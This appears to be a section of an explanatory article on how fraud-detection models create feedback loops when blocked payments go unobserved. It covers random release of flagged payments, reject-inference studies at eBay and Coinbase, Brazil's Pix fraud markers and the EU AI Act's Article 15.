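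Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) say in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that companies commonly reuse blocked cases as examples of fraud. They simulated the consequences with more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large retail bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. The models were meant to flag no more than 5% of honest applicants. Banks usually set such a limit because people they wrongly flag may go to a competitor. Each month in the simulation, they trained a new model on data in which everyone flagged by the earlier models counted as a fraudster.

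Even a 5% limit produces many false records when fraud is rare. If 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, the first model wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants. The bank then has 595 fraud records, including those for frauds the model missed, and about five in six are for honest applicants.

Suppose the next 10,000 applications are similar, and the new model has learned to flag people like those 495. These flags look correct in the bank's records, so the model can flag another 5% of the 9,405 people who still look honest, or about 470. It now wrongly flags 965 people, almost 10% of the honest applicants, but the bank still measures the rate as 5%.

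In the simulation, the true rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30% over four rounds, although the records still showed about 5% overall. For younger applicants, the paper gives 15% for both the first and last rounds but also describes a threefold increase, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

Pombal and colleagues then tried setting a separate threshold for each age group to give both the same recorded error rate, but the gap between their true error rates still tended to widen. Dropping older training data seemed to bring the recorded rate closer to the true one, but it also increased the difference between the age groups. The applications came from a real bank, but they were for opening accounts rather than making payments, and the repeated retraining was simulated. The results show how badly the practice can go wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens at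 banks.

### Releasing a few payments at random

Manapat's solution was to let a small random share of flagged payments through and see what happened. Suppose the processor releases 50 of its 1,000 flagged payments, and cardholders later dispute 20 of them. The estimated fraud rate among flagged payments is 20/50, or 40%. Its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%.

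As a result, the processor or its shops lose money to 20 frauds that the model would have stopped, but 30 honest customers can complete their purchases. Releasing 200 payments would reduce the standard error to about 3 points but let through about 80 frauds.

The processor released 1 in 20 flagged payments, the same rate as in the random checks of benefit claimants, so each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones. The 20 frauds represent 400, and the 30 honest payments represent 600. When the processor retrains its model, it gives each released payment a weight of 20 and each approved payment a weight of 1, and drops the 950 that stayed blocked. Adding the 200 frauds among approved payments gives an estimated total of 600 frauds, so the processor can estimate that its model catches about two thirds of fraud.

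The same 50 payments can be used to test a different threshold. Suppose 25 of them scored between 50 and 70, including 2 frauds, and the other 25 scored higher, including 18 frauds. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 would then let through about 500 more payments, about 40 fraudulent and 460 honest. Because the sample is small, the number of extra frauds could plausibly be from about 5 to 130.

Releasing all flagged payments at the same rate wastes money on near-certain fraud. Manapat therefore recommended releasing more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. If payments with a score of 100 have a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, each one released gets a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked its model's performance this way over 90-day windows, the estimates jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

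Thieves who keep retrying a card cause another problem. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a thief who tried ten times would get at least one payment through 40% of the time. Manapat advised making one random decision for the whole checkout session, because ten attempts by one thief aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. This rule also makes retrying less useful.

Later work has refined how to choose which cases to release or check. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring payments where a mistake would cost little or where the model is uncertain. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that investigates only the highest-scoring claims may never learn the true pattern of fraud. The paper instead proposes choosing claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked.

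### Guessing what would have happened

Two company studies from 2026 try to learn about blocked payments without releasing any. In the first, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system for the marketplace eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. (This is a training set, so the ratio needn't match eBay's overall blocking rate.)

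The system learned by earning points for good decisions, under rules written by a language model. For approved payments, the points depended on whether the payment had turned out to be fraudulent. Blocked payments had no such outcome, so their points depended mainly on a model's prediction instead. This was eBay's newest risk score, adjusted for the type of buyer.

Qu and colleagues tested the system on payments from April to July 2026, with thresholds that caught 80% to 90% of fraud by value. On average, 45.8% of the money it blocked was fraudulent, compared with 42.5% for a system trained only on approved payments. The improvement is useful, but blocked payments from the test months had no known outcomes either, so the test can't show whether the system classifies such payments correctly. Qu and colleagues also warn that their method could carry over the bias of the system that originally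 blocked the payments.

The second study, by Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) in *SR-Fraud*, comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Their system uses a language model to rate payments from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. To decide whether it can safely release some payments rated 4, it uses the outcomes of payments rated 3, which it allowed. This assumes that fraud among the blocked payments resembles fraud among slightly less suspicious ones.

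Each week the system also adjusted its rules to correct past mistakes. In the version that performed best overall, these corrections raised the share of stolen money it caught by 19 percentage points, but raised the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent by only 5. Tan and colleagues think one reason may be that missed fraud eventually leads to a dispute, whereas blocking an honest customer's payment leaves no such evidence.

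### When fraudsters adapt

Blocking a payment makes the fraud prediction self-defeating because it stops the theft. Thieves can also make later flags wrong by changing their methods. Suppose a model flags orders above $500 from new accounts, and thieves switch to several orders of $90. Large orders from new accounts are now mostly legitimate, but the model keeps flagging them and misses the small fraudulent ones.

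Randomly releasing some payments that would otherwise be blocked can help a processor tell whether thieves have changed tactics or their fraud is only missing from the records. The fraud rate among released large orders might fall from 40% to 5% if thieves have stopped placing such orders, but it will stay near 40% if they are still placing them and the processor is blocking most of them.

Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters adapting by adding two artificial clues to the bank's data. The clues helped reveal fraudsters in one group during training but became useless in the test period. Models trained with the clues were less accurate and less fair than models trained without them, because they had relied on the clues and neglected other patterns. Pombal and colleagues assumed that fraudsters would adapt, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly real ones do.

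Fraud changed in the eighth of the nine weeks of Coinbase data, when a coordinated attack produced 206 low-value frauds. Tan and colleagues found that periodically retraining a conventional model raised the share of these frauds it caught by only 9 percentage points. Their own system beat the model without retraining by 42 points, mostly by comparing each payment with the customer's recent behaviour, and it didn't have to wait for disputes about the new attack. However, the test replayed past payments, so the thieves couldn't respond to the new system.

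Changes in fraud can also hurt honest customers. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. When the mix of frauds changed after the scoring model's training period, 5% to 14% more honest payments were blocked, depending on the policy.

### Customers marked as fraudsters

A fraud marker applies to a customer rather than a single payment. According to *PixSim*, if an institution marks one of its own customers or accepts a fraud report about one, a Brazilian rule in force since 30 September 2025 requires it to reject every Pix payment to or from that user and account, except returned money.

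The marker therefore means that no one sees how any of the person's later Pix payments would have turned out, including ordinary ones that might have shown that the marker was a mistake. An honest customer could be unable to receive wages or pay rent through Pix. A false accusation could then make someone miss payments, as with the Dutch label of "intent or gross negligence".

This is limited evidence about what happens to marked customers. The rule sets out what institutions must do, but a simulation of payments can't show how many markers are wrong, how many people lose their accounts, or how long it takes to get an account back. Even the benefits are hard to measure. *PixSim* found no figure for how much fraud Brazilian institutions prevent before the money moves, in central bank documents or in a 2026 survey by the banking federation Febraban.

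The Swedish study of default flags suggests a way to measure the harm. If markers expired at different times for otherwise similar people, researchers could compare those people's employment, debts and access to accounts.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Random release could be one such measure, though the article doesn't prescribe a method. It also leaves open whether a system "continues to learn" if a company periodically replaces its model with a retrained one.

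The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but that it then applies even when a lender also uses the output to assess creditworthiness. A mistaken fraud flag could therefore contribute to someone being refused a loan, even though Article 15's requirement to limit feedback loops did not apply to the system that produced the flag. Systems for detecting money laundering are also outside the credit category unless they are meant to assess creditworthiness as well.

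Under the draft, a system that only sets prices also falls outside the high-risk category, even if it uses a credit score from elsewhere. Yet setting the interest rate is the step that can make a forecast of default partly self-fulfilling. A system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price would count as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply to lenders from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Even then, a payment processor that uses its model only to detect fraud will probably have no duty under Article 15.
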